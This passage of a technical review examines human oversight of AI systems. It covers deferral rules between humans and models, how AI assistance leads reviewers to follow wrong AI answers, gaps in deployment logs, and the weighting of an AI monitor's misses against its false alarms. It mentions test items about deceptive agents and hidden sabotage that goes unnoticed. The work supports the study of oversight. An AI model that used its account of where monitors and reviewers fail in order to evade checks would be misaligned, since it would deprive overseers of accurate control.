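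Lu and colleagues attribute this plateau to routers mostly learning which models are good overall, and choosing those models even on questions where a weaker one happens to be right. In their own benchmark of nine models, at most three models answered correctly on 14% of the questions, and these accounted for 65% of the gap to the union score. On average, the routers missed an available right answer on 66% of these questions, compared with 7% of the others. Some pairs of routers made different choices on as many as 70% of questions, but the typical difference in accuracy between routers was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because the questions that only one router in a pair got right were split almost evenly between the two.

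To check how much of this gap came from lucky answers, Lu and colleagues took ten answers from each model and counted the model as correct only if most of them were right. The union score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which still left 93% of the gap. Luck on a single try therefore explains little of the gap, though a model that repeats the same lucky guess would still be counted as correct.

The routers were also tested with better training, to see whether inadequate training explained their shortfall. Increasing the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, using a larger language encoder and retraining the whole system raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points across eight routers. The routers remained 13.3 points below the union score, and the simple method based on similar questions matched their average.

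### What the theory rules out

The most general negative result is in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025). The paper considers two or more sources that each give a calibrated probability for a yes/no question, and a fixed rule that turns those probabilities into one answer. It proves that the rule must follow the same source essentially every time even to guarantee that it is never less accurate than the worst source, whatever the data.

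A small example shows how calibrated sources can mislead. For each of 15 items, sources A and B both give a probability that the answer is yes.

| Items | A's probability | B's probability | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| **1** | 90% | 20% | No |
| **1** | 20% | 90% | No |
| **3** | 20% | 20% | No |
| **1** | 20% | 20% | Yes |

Both sources are calibrated. Each gives a probability of 90% on ten items, nine of which are yes, and 20% on five items, one of which is yes. Each is right on 13 of the 15 items. They disagree on two items, and following the more confident source gives "yes" on both, since 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. Both answers are wrong, so the rule is right on only 12 items, one fewer than either source alone. Averaging the probabilities gives 55% on the same two items, which leads to the same two errors. The union score is 14 out of 15.

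A is right on 90% of all the items to which it assigns 90% confidence, but not on 90% of those where B disagrees. Deferral depends on how the two sources behave together, which the calibration of each one does not measure.

The one exception is when a calibrated source gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. It is then always right, so a rule can safely follow it. This guarantee doesn't hold at 99% confidence. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main decision and having the other overrule only obvious errors, as automated line calls do in tennis.

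The theorem shows that calibration alone can't guarantee that deferral will succeed, though it may still work in practice. Anyone with past data on both sources can do better. In the example, they would see that the answer is "no" whenever the sources disagree, and a rule that used this would score 14 out of 15. Fitting sets provide this kind of information, but only for tasks like those in the set. Shi and colleagues kept CulturalBench and SHADE-Arena out of their fitting data, so their rules lacked this information for those two datasets.

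Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) present a second negative result in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*. They argue that if the correlation between human and AI errors is above a certain threshold, no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better source. For two equally accurate sources with accuracy near 50%, the threshold roughly equals the accuracy. In their example, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time. Combining their confidence could improve their accuracy if their error correlation were 0.40, but not if it were 0.80.

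The threshold is unreliable away from 50% accuracy. For two sources with the same accuracy *a*, the published formula simplifies to *a*²/(1 − *a*). That gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 2.25 at 75%, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues also state that near-perfect sources need almost uncorrelated errors, the opposite of what the formula implies. They note that the formula is exact only near 50% and that the general case depends on how well each source's confidence separates right from wrong.

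This result can't explain the disappointing oversight experiments. The error correlation between the humans and Sonnet was 0.41, well below the threshold on either reading, so a gain was possible according to this theory, but the rules didn't achieve it. The result also assumes a particular statistical model of confidence, and it doesn't apply when people and AI systems reach new answers by discussing a problem.

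Rabanser and Papernot's work is more useful for finding out what went wrong. They compare a real model that can decline to answer with an ideal one whose confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. An AI with 68.9% accuracy and ideal confidence could answer 68.9% of the items without error. If it deferred the rest to a human, the team would reach the union score, because the human would receive exactly the items the AI would have got wrong.

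They list five reasons why a real model falls short of this ideal:

- The available information doesn't determine the answer.
- The model is too weak to learn the right pattern.
- Its confidence ranks some wrong answers above right ones.
- The sample is too small to set or test a threshold accurately.
- Training was imperfect, or the new cases differ from the old ones.

They also express these as five error terms whose sum is at least as large as the shortfall. The terms work better as a checklist than as a calculation, because the second term, as they define it, is largest when the true answer is certainly "no" and the model correctly says "no". For the deception datasets, where AUROC was about 0.50, the obvious first thing to check is the ranking of the confidence scores.

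### Whether better rules could do more

These experiments don't prove that the rest of the headroom can't be captured. Shihab and colleagues point out that a failed rule shows only that rules of that kind, trained on that data, didn't find a useful pattern. Their intervals are also wide enough to allow for much better rules. On ARC-Challenge, the upper limit for the best tested gain was 12.2 points, more than the measured gap of 9.7.

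A deferral rule may capture more with some signals than with others. Lu and colleagues' experiments make it unlikely that more training data alone will much improve routers that use only the question. They suggest letting each model start on the problem and routing based on the partial attempts. Oversight has an advantage here because the human and the AI have often both answered before anyone needs to choose, so a rule can use their reasons and evidence. But using the answers did not help consistently when Shihab and colleagues tested a verifier that did so. It raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.3% on ARC-Challenge, the best result of any rule there, but it did worse than the best single model on HellaSwag and GSM8K and tied with it on MMLU.

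To claim that a signal is useless, a researcher needs an upper limit on how well any rule could do with it. Shihab and colleagues give a method for signals with a limited number of values, such as task types or bands of confidence. The researcher fixes the groups before seeing the test results. For each group and source, the researcher then estimates the share of all items that are in that group and that the source gets right, and puts a confidence interval around the estimate, dividing the permitted error among the intervals. Adding up the highest upper limit from each group gives an upper limit on the signal-restricted ceiling. With eight datasets as the groups and two sources, this takes 16 intervals. Finer groups can capture more of the difference between the sources, but each contains fewer items, so the intervals widen and the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful.

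The resulting limit applies only to the stated signal. In the larger study, a rule that uses only the dataset names can capture at most about 1.1 of the 12.1 points of headroom, subject to sampling error. A rule that reads the transcripts might capture more.

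## Scoring teams in which the human sees the AI's answer

A deferral rule chooses between two answers that already exist, but in most human oversight the reviewer reads the AI's verdict or its summary of the case before deciding. The union score uses answers that people gave without seeing the AI's output, so it can be far too high or too low for such a team.

Xu and colleagues found examples of both when they tested subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini broke each question into subtasks, raters helped with the ones it was unsure about, and GPT-5-mini put together a final answer. On 17 transcripts from the three deception datasets, the team was wrong every time with subtask delegation, although at least one of the unassisted raters and the AI had been right on 15 of them.

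The method failed because GPT-5-mini split the topic of each conversation into subtasks and dropped the question about the conversation. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The subtasks were ten questions about gardening, such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. By contrast, the same method beat a union score of zero on the Humanity's Last Exam questions.

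Ferrario and colleagues point out that an interacting team can settle on an answer that neither member gave at first, so both outcomes are possible. The union of separate answers therefore doesn't predict such a team's score or set a strict upper limit on it.

### Splitting human accuracy by whether the AI was right

A more useful way to score such a team is to split the human's accuracy in two. Call the AI's accuracy *a*, the human's accuracy on items the AI gets right *q*₁, and the human's accuracy on items the AI gets wrong *q*₀. Then

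human accuracy = *a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀

*q*₀ matters most for oversight because it is the share of the AI's errors that the human catches. A reviewer who copied every AI answer would have a *q*₁ of 100% and a *q*₀ of zero. The reviewer's overall accuracy would still equal the AI's, which might be high.

Shi and colleagues calculated both quantities for two kinds of assistance. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The candidates were in random order, and raters couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred or how confident it was. In the second, Gemini divided the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit. The table below gives the accuracy of three-person votes on all 3,957 items. The figures for items the AI got right follow from the published accuracies and changes.

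| | AI right: alone | AI right: assisted | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: assisted | All items: alone | All items: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers (Sonnet)** | 76.3% | 83.6% | 36.7% | 20.6% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| **Subtasks (Gemini)** | 77.8% | 89.3% | 36.2% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

With candidate answers, the raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors (a drop of about 220), but they also made about 190 fewer mistakes on the items Sonnet got right. These changes almost cancel out, so overall accuracy barely moved and, taken alone, would suggest that the assistance had done very little.

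The change also reduced how much a deferral rule could gain. The opportunity fell from 12.7% of items to about 7.1% with Sonnet, and from 13.2% to about 8.0% with Gemini. The union of Sonnet's answers and the human answers was 78.0% when the humans were unassisted and about 72.4% when they were assisted.

Subtasks still made the team more accurate than either member alone. On the test items, the assisted raters scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini and 64.6% for unassisted raters. That is a capture rate of about 12%, and the 95% interval for the gain over Gemini excludes zero. The same assistance can therefore make a team more accurate while making the human a weaker check on the AI.

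This conflict will probably become harder to notice as models improve. Assistance changes overall accuracy by

*a* × (gain where the AI is right) − (1 − *a*) × (loss where the AI is wrong)

For candidate answers, the assistance raised accuracy by 7.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 16.1 points when the AI was wrong, so it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 69% of the time. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. If it had been right 95% of the time, with the same gain and loss, overall accuracy would have risen by 6.1 points, but raters would still have caught 44% fewer of the remaining errors than without assistance.

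### Unsafe plans and the limits of the comparison

The clearest safety result comes from the household robot tasks in SafeAgentBench. Raters working alone missed 10.3% of the detailed plans that were unsafe. They missed 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned raters to these conditions at random. They collected answers for the conditions in separate studies over about a month, and they describe the differences as observational. This matters most for SafeAgentBench, where 11 people gave the unassisted answers, 21 gave the answers with candidates and 43 gave the answers with subtasks. If the 11 were unusually cautious, they would have refused more plans, both unsafe and safe, which is the pattern in the results.

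Differences between the groups of raters are a less likely explanation for the main result than assisted raters following the AI. A less able group would have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong. With both kinds of assistance, the assisted raters did better where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong, as they would if they were following it.

The split depends on whether the model was right when it answered alone, but raters didn't always see that answer. On FACTS Search, for example, the model that answered alone had web search, which the assistant lacked. Candidate answers lowered human accuracy there by 26.3 points, partly because the assistant was worse.

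### How raters came to follow wrong answers

Hiding the model's preferred answer did not stop raters from choosing it. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right. Among responses that picked a candidate, only 11% picked the right one on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Both datasets offer two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time on average. But the items were also hard for people without assistance. Their votes were right on about 28% of Sonnet's errors on Liar's Bench and 36% on Attune.

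In one Liar's Bench case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference answer was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. The assisted raters saw a rationale for each answer, and the rationale for "deceptive" was that the agent was trying to obscure the reason for the trade. All three chose "deceptive", although they were less confident than the unassisted raters. A deferral rule would have passed this item to the human because Sonnet's confidence was low, but the human would have corrected the error only if working unassisted.

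Subtasks caused different problems. On CulturalBench, Gemini supplied answers to 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. In one Attune case, raters had to choose between two replies to a user worried about writing for streaming audiences. Gemini's subtasks were to decide which reply validated the concern with more empathy and which was better overall, and it had already answered "Option B" to both. All three assisted raters chose B, while all three unassisted raters chose the correct reply, A.

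Subtasks can also lead a team away from a correct answer that the AI already has. Gemini correctly answered the question about the Danish film director, but the interface showed raters only its subtasks. The three raters each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, such as a film producer's birth year, and each named a different wrong director. The union score would count this question as solved because Gemini was right.

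Applying a deferral rule afterwards can't fully correct this. Shi and colleagues combined individual raters' answers with the model's, using the rater's answer only when the rater was more confident. Most of the benefit of assistance disappeared, because the benefit came from items where the rule would have used the AI's correct answer anyway, but some of the harm remained. On items the AI got wrong, the combined answer was 7.2 points less accurate when raters had candidate answers than when they were unassisted. With subtasks it was 1.7 points less accurate, though the interval for that difference includes zero. Raters who used subtasks were also more confident, so the rule chose their answers more often.

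### Earlier studies of assistance

Researchers had found this pattern before anyone applied it to language-model oversight. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eight studies in which an AI explained its recommendations to people. The explanations made people more accurate, but in every study the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time.

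Bansal and colleagues suspected that these AI systems were too much more accurate than their human partners for the humans to add much. They therefore picked items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and ran experiments with 1,626 participants on beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions. This time the teams beat both the human and the AI in every condition. But explanations were no better than showing the AI's confidence, because they often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which left little net change.

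Jain and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as finding that human-AI teams frequently do worse than one of their members would alone. Teams are more likely to succeed if the human is the stronger partner, or if the AI does only part of the task. As models improve, the human is becoming less likely to be the stronger partner in most AI oversight.

### Two suggested answers on difficult questions

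Xu and colleagues tested AI assistance on the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The raters' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

| | Items | Unassisted | With two suggestions | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
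| **AI wrong** | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, since the suggestions helped significantly only where the AI was right. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the difference between the gains where the AI was right and where it was wrong could be chance. It is 12.1 points, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 7 points. Raters in the larger study corrected fewer of the AI's errors with suggestions than they did alone, but raters in this study did not.

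Raters adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They rejected wrong suggestions somewhat more often than right ones, but not often enough to be a reliable check. When they did reject a wrong suggestion, the answer they gave instead was right only 28.9% of the time.

Subtask delegation avoided this overreliance but did no better overall. Raters corrected 20.5% of the AI's errors, about the same as without help, and they were right on only 35.8% of the items the AI got right.

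### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues have the best evidence that assistance can help without making people follow the AI's mistakes. They ran ten groups of raters at the same time, one unassisted and nine shown different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. No rater was in more than one group. The results below are for the 280 sentences that their deferral rule sent to humans. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

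| What raters saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing from the AI** | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Search results and quoted evidence** | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| **Evidence, reasoning and verdict** | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure can be calculated from the others in its row. Raters who saw the AI's full output did best where the AI was right, but they judged correctly in fewer than half of the cases where it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations improved where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so a rater could use them without accepting the AI's conclusion.

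Other ways of limiting the AI's influence worked less well. One group saw a "debate", which consisted of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. These raters didn't follow the AI when it was wrong, but they also gained nothing when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%. They may have ignored the two long texts.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a separate comparison, raters could double their pay by being right on at least 80% of their sentences. Unassisted raters caught more of the AI's errors with this bonus (67.1% against 61.4%). But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on the sentences the AI got wrong than unassisted raters with the same bonus.

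Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with evidence so they could use majority votes. On the 280 sentences, these votes were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted votes in the first round. Combining them with the AI's answers on the other 1,638 sentences gave a score of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the unassisted votes were combined with the same answers.

### How practice changed the result

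The two-point increase from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates how much the evidence helped. The unassisted votes came from the first round of the study, while the new ratings came from a pool that included people who had already done the task. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. The ten-group comparison avoids most of this problem because the groups worked at the same time. Its six-point gain for individual raters on 280 sentences amounts to about 0.9 points on the full set of 1,918.

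A later round measured what happened as raters gained experience. Unassisted individuals were now right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, which was already slightly better than the earlier raters had done with evidence. The combined scores were:

| Human answers used for the low-confidence sentences | Combined score |
|---|---|
| **Unassisted** | 90.3% |
| **With search results and evidence** | 90.5% |
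| **With evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence** | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and individual raters who saw the full output now did significantly worse than unassisted ones. Perhaps experienced raters could find the evidence themselves, so the AI's search helped them little, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them.

Practice is only one possible explanation, because Jain and colleagues didn't assign some raters to practise and others not to. Less able raters may have dropped out, and some raters had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Whatever the cause, a developer who measured the benefit of assistance once and relied on that figure for a year could be wrong about its size or even its direction.

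### What deployment records leave out

Researchers can ask one group of raters to work alone and another to work with the AI. A company that uses human reviewers normally has records of only the AI's output and the reviewer's final decision, not the decision the reviewer would have made without seeing the output.

Suppose the AI was wrong on 100 of 1,000 logged cases, and reviewers overruled it on 20 of those 100. The log would be the same whether those reviewers, working alone, would have caught 20 of the errors or 60. Seeing the AI's answer did no harm in the first case, but in the second it made them miss 40 more errors.

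A union score calculated from such a log can therefore understate how useful people are, as the 72.4% for Sonnet and the assisted raters would have.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the AI doesn't show how they would have answered without seeing its answer. Agreement on 97% of cases could mean that the AI is nearly always right, that reviewers approve whatever it outputs, or that the same cases are difficult for both. Researchers have to collect the reviewers' independent answers deliberately.

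### Withholding the AI's output at random

The most direct method is to hide the AI's output from reviewers on a random sample of cases:

1. Run the AI on every case and save its answer.
2. Before a reviewer opens the case, use a random number to decide whether to show that answer.
3. Have the same reviewers handle both kinds of case, with the same time limits and instructions.
4. Establish reference answers without telling the graders which cases had the AI's output.
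5. Compare the reviewers' accuracy on the two kinds of case, separately for the AI's errors and its correct answers.

The cases with the output hidden provide independent pairs of human and AI answers, which the developer can use to calculate the four cells and the union score. The cases with the output visible show how well the actual team performs. Because the hidden cases are chosen at random, the reviewers and the difficulty of the cases should be about the same in both groups. The comparison by Shi and colleagues did not have this random assignment.

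The main difficulty is that only the AI's errors provide information about *q*₀, and they are rare. Suppose assistance lowers *q*₀ from 36.7% to 20.6%, as candidate answers did. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a developer needs about 70 AI errors among the cases where the AI's output is hidden, even with a very large number of visible cases. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the developer would have to hide its output on about 1,400 cases. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the developer would have to hide about 7,000. These numbers would be higher if the cases resembled one another or there were few reviewers.

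Developers can reduce grading substantially by starting with the disagreements. Opportunity and risk consist entirely of cases where the human and the AI disagree, so having experts grade every disagreement among the hidden cases is enough to estimate the headroom. Estimating the union score or *q*₀ also requires grading a random sample of the agreements, because they contain most of the shared failures.

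Random withholding measures reviewers who usually have the AI's help, and they may not perform like people who always work alone. They could be out of practice, or have learned from the AI's output on earlier cases. They might also take more care when the output is missing, because they know nobody else has checked the case. Assigning whole teams to work without the AI for several weeks would avoid some of these effects. But precision would then depend more on the number of teams than on the number of cases, and ten teams would be a small sample.

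Hiding the output may also put people at risk if the AI is good at catching serious harm. The developer can reduce that risk by revealing the AI's answer as soon as the reviewer submits a decision and sending any disagreement to a second reviewer before anyone acts. The reviewer's first decision is still independent of the AI.

### Recording a first answer before showing the AI's

For every case, a developer could have the reviewer record an answer before seeing the AI's output, then confirm or change that answer. Each case then has an unassisted human answer, an AI answer and a final answer, so the developer can compare all three on the same cases.

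The record also contains every change of mind, so the developer can count how many reviewers started with the right answer when the AI was wrong and then dropped it. When the AI was right, the record includes the human mistakes that its output corrected. If reviewers rarely caught the AI's errors initially, better training or more time might help. If they caught many but then deferred to the AI, the way the interface presents the AI's output is a more likely cause.

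But asking reviewers for a first answer can change their final one. Shi and colleagues suggest testing it as a form of assistance, because earlier research found that people rely less on an AI's mistakes when they have to commit to an answer first. The final answers may therefore be better than those of reviewers who see the AI's output from the start, so they can't be used to measure how well those reviewers do. Reviewers who know that help is coming may also put little effort into the first answer, which would make unassisted people look worse than they are.

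To study the ordinary arrangement, a developer can randomly assign cases to three procedures: the reviewer sees the AI's output before answering, answers before seeing it, or never sees it. Comparing reviewers' first answers under the last two would show whether they take those answers less seriously when they expect help.

### Cases the human never sees

A deferral rule creates another gap in the records if people review only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, because the rest get no human answers. The missing cases include those where the AI is confident and wrong, which may be where oversight is most valuable. In the test by Shi and colleagues, five identical answers from Sonnet counted as full confidence, and a rule based on this measure missed 39 human corrections on unsafe SafeAgentBench tasks. The researchers could count these corrections only because people had answered every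 item, including those the rule would not have sent them.

Comparing cases just above and below the threshold can show how deferral affects accuracy there. If the rule defers every case with confidence of 62% or lower, cases at 61% and 63% are probably similar in most other ways, so a jump in accuracy between them is evidence of deferral's effect at that point. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It can't measure the effect on cases at 99% confidence. To estimate that, the developer has to send a random sample of those cases to reviewers regardless of the rule.

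### When outcomes are known for only some decisions

Even a complete set of human and AI answers is of limited use without reference answers, and in deployment the reviewer's decision often determines whether a reference answer becomes available. If a reviewer allows an AI agent to take an action, any harm may later be discovered, but if the reviewer blocks it, nobody finds out what would have happened. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

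Suppose an AI monitor recommends allowing or blocking each of 1,000 actions, and a reviewer makes the final decision.

| Monitor's recommendation | Reviewer's decision | Actions | Outcome observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | Allow | 940 | Yes |
| **Block** | Allow | 10 | Yes |
| **Allow** | Block | 30 | No |
| **Block** | Block | 20 | No |

The 30 actions in the third row are the ones on which the reviewer may have caught harm that the monitor missed. Human review prevented harm in 3% of all cases if all 30 were harmful, and only caused delays if none were. The log is compatible with both, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. A developer who calculates accuracy only from cases with known outcomes leaves out all 30, and therefore every harmful action that only the human would have stopped.

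The simplest remedy is for experts to examine a random sample of the blocked actions without knowing what the monitor or reviewer decided. If they examine 15 of the 30 and judge nine harmful, the best estimate is that 18 of the 30 are harmful. Developers may also be able to replay blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system and observe the result. Where the stakes are low enough, they could let a small random share of blocked actions go ahead.

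Differences between reviewers can help too, as long as cases are assigned at random. A lenient reviewer allows some actions that a strict one would block, so the outcomes of the lenient reviewer's cases help estimate what the strict one prevents. This comparison fails for actions that every reviewer would block, since nobody observes their outcomes.

The recorded outcomes of allowed actions can also be wrong. Hidden sabotage may go unnoticed for months, and until someone finds it, the log will show the action as harmless and the decision to allow it as correct. If the monitor and the reviewer both missed the sabotage, the log will show that both were right. Developers therefore need experts to examine a random sample of the allowed actions as well, including those on which the monitor and the reviewer agreed.

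## Converting accuracy into oversight value

In an accuracy score, catching an act of sabotage counts the same as letting a harmless action through. Among the insider-trading reports that Shi and colleagues used, for example, only the humans cleared 31 of the honest ones and only Sonnet caught four of the deceptive ones, so the honest reports added nearly eight times as much to the union score. A developer would probably weigh the two groups differently, because a missed deception can do far more harm than a false alarm. Harmful actions are also much rarer in ordinary use than in most test sets, and people have time to check only some actions.

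### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An AI monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. A human reviewer flags 70% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones. Their errors are independent within each group. The developer can block an action when either of them flags it, or only when both do.

| | Catches | False alarms | Accuracy |
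|---|---|---|---|
| **AI alone** | 80 | 495 | 94.9% |
| **Human alone** | 70 | 990 | 89.8% |
| **Either flags** | 94 | 1,436 | 85.6% |
| **Both flag** | 56 | 50 | 99.1% |
| **Union score** | 94 | 50 | 99.4% |

If an action is blocked when either the human or the AI flags it, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it (20% × 30% = 6%), but every harmless action that either one flags is also blocked. Requiring both to flag an action causes very few false alarms but misses 44% of harmful actions.

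In effect, the union score applies the either-flags rule to the harmful actions and the both-flag rule to the harmless ones. This gives it 94 catches and 50 false alarms, a combination neither rule achieves on its own. To match it, someone would have to pick out the 38 harmful actions among the 1,424 on which the human and the AI disagree.

Accuracy is a poor measure of oversight value here, even without the union. Blocking nothing would be more accurate than the AI, at 99%. The headroom is 4.6 points, or about 460 actions, but only 14 of those are harmful actions that the AI missed. The other 446 are false alarms that the human would have avoided.

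Now suppose the errors overlap more. The individual rates stay the same, but the human and the AI miss the same 15 harmful actions instead of 6, and wrongly flag the same 300 harmless ones instead of 50.

| | Catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Either flags** | 85 | 1,185 |
| **Both flag** | 65 | 300 |
| **Union score** | 85 | 300 |

If the human's errors are independent of the AI's, adding the human under the either-flags rule yields 14 more catches than the AI alone, with 67 extra false alarms per additional catch. If their errors overlap, it yields five more catches, with 138 extra false alarms per additional catch.

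### Putting costs on the errors

Let *π* be the share of actions that are harmful, *M* the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *R* the cost of one human review. Then

expected cost per action = *π* × miss rate × *M* + (1 − *π*) × false alarm rate × *F* + share reviewed × *R*

Without oversight, the expected cost is *πM*, so the expected value of oversight is *πM* minus the cost above.

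The amount of human time depends on the rule. Under the both-flag rule, the reviewer only has to read the 575 actions that the AI flags. Under the either-flags rule, the reviewer has to read the other 9,425. Suppose the reviewer judges these as accurately as before, a false alarm costs 1 unit and a review costs 0.1. With independent errors, the total costs are:

| Cost of a miss | AI alone | Both flag | Either flags |
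|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 695 | **547** | 2,438 |
| **100** | **2,495** | 4,507 | 2,978 |
| **300** | 6,495 | 13,307 | **4,178** |

Each system is the best choice in one row, although no system's error rates change between rows. Developers will rarely know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but they may be able to agree on a range. Here the both-flag rule is better than the AI alone if a miss is less than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and the either-flags rule is better than the AI alone if a miss is more than about 135 times as bad.

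Accuracy can also poorly predict how much human time a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Rare harm and limited review

Under the either-flags rule, about 6% of the blocked actions are harmful (94 out of 1,530). This share, called precision, would fall to 0.6% if only 0.1% of actions were harmful, and rise to 87% on a test set that was half harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use.

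*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, recalculated precision assuming that 8% of cases are bad. The requirements were a miss rate of at most 25% and precision of at least 70%, and no model met both. None of the systems in the example would meet both either. At 8%, the AI alone would have a precision of 58% and the either-flags rule 36%. The both-flag rule would reach 91%, but it misses 44% of the harmful actions.

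Review capacity can determine which rule to use before anyone compares costs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an earlier experiment in which people could review only 2% of an agent's transcripts, which limits how many false alarms a monitor can raise. If the limit in the example were 2% of harmless actions, or 198 false alarms, only the both-flag rule would stay within it, and that rule catches the fewest harmful actions. The developer could instead make the AI's threshold stricter to reduce false alarms, but the AI would then catch fewer harmful actions too.

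### What the human's answers are worth

A decision-theoretic alternative to the union score asks how much the human's answers could add if someone made the best possible use of them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, start with a payoff for each decision in each situation. In their weather example, getting caught without an umbrella costs 100 and carrying one on a dry day costs 50. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each situation is, given the available information, and picks the decision with the best average payoff. If *R* now stands for that average payoff, the value of adding the human's answers to the AI's is

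*R*(AI and human answers) − *R*(AI answers)

In the 10,000-action example with independent errors, the ideal decision-maker sees one of four combinations of flags:

| Who flags the action | Harmful | Harmless | Block if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 56 | 50 | 0.9 false alarms |
| **AI only** | 24 | 446 | 19 false alarms |
| **Human only** | 14 | 941 | 67 false alarms |
| **Neither** | 6 | 8,465 | 1,411 false alarms |

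For instance, blocking the actions that only the human flags prevents 14 misses but causes 941 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than 67 false alarms. The next table compares the gain over the AI alone with the gain that the union score implies. It does not account for review time.

| Cost of a miss | Gain implied by the union | Gain from the best use of both flags |
|---|---|---|
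| **10** | 586 | 206 |
| **50** | 1,146 | 0 |
| **100** | 1,846 | 460 |
| **300** | 4,646 | 3,260 |

When a miss costs 50, the best decision is to follow the AI whatever the human thinks, so the human's answers are worth nothing. When a miss costs 100, they are worth 460, less than the 943 it would cost to have the human read the actions the AI doesn't flag. The headroom is 4.6 points in every row. Overlapping errors reduce the value of the human's answers. When a miss costs 300, the value falls from 3,260 to 810, which is also less than the cost of the reading.

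The union score can also understate the value of information, because the ideal decision-maker doesn't have to pick one of the two answers. If the human and the AI both usually clear a type of transcript, but past cases show that most transcripts of that type are harmful, the ideal decision-maker would block them. The union score counts those cases as shared failures.

To estimate this value, researchers train a model on past cases to predict the chance of harm from the available information, then work out the best decision for each case. If the model memorises its training cases, the estimate will be too high. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, addresses this by calculating upper and lower limits for a decision-maker who must choose between the human's answer and the AI's. The upper limit treats every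 distinct case as a separate type. If no two cases are alike and answers are simply right or wrong, it equals the union score. The lower limit groups similar cases and checks the result on cases held back from the grouping.

The 2024 paper also separates two reasons why a team falls short: following the AI too often or too rarely, and following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school admission questions from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected overreliance. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering their general trust in the AI would not have helped much. The main analysis used the upper limit, which exaggerates the total loss, but the researchers report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together.

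Real teams often use much less information than they have. In the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's first judgements about 15%. People's final judgements, made after seeing the AI's predictions, contained only 30%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also distinguishes a signal's value under optimal use from the value people get from it, since they can misread it or weight it wrongly.

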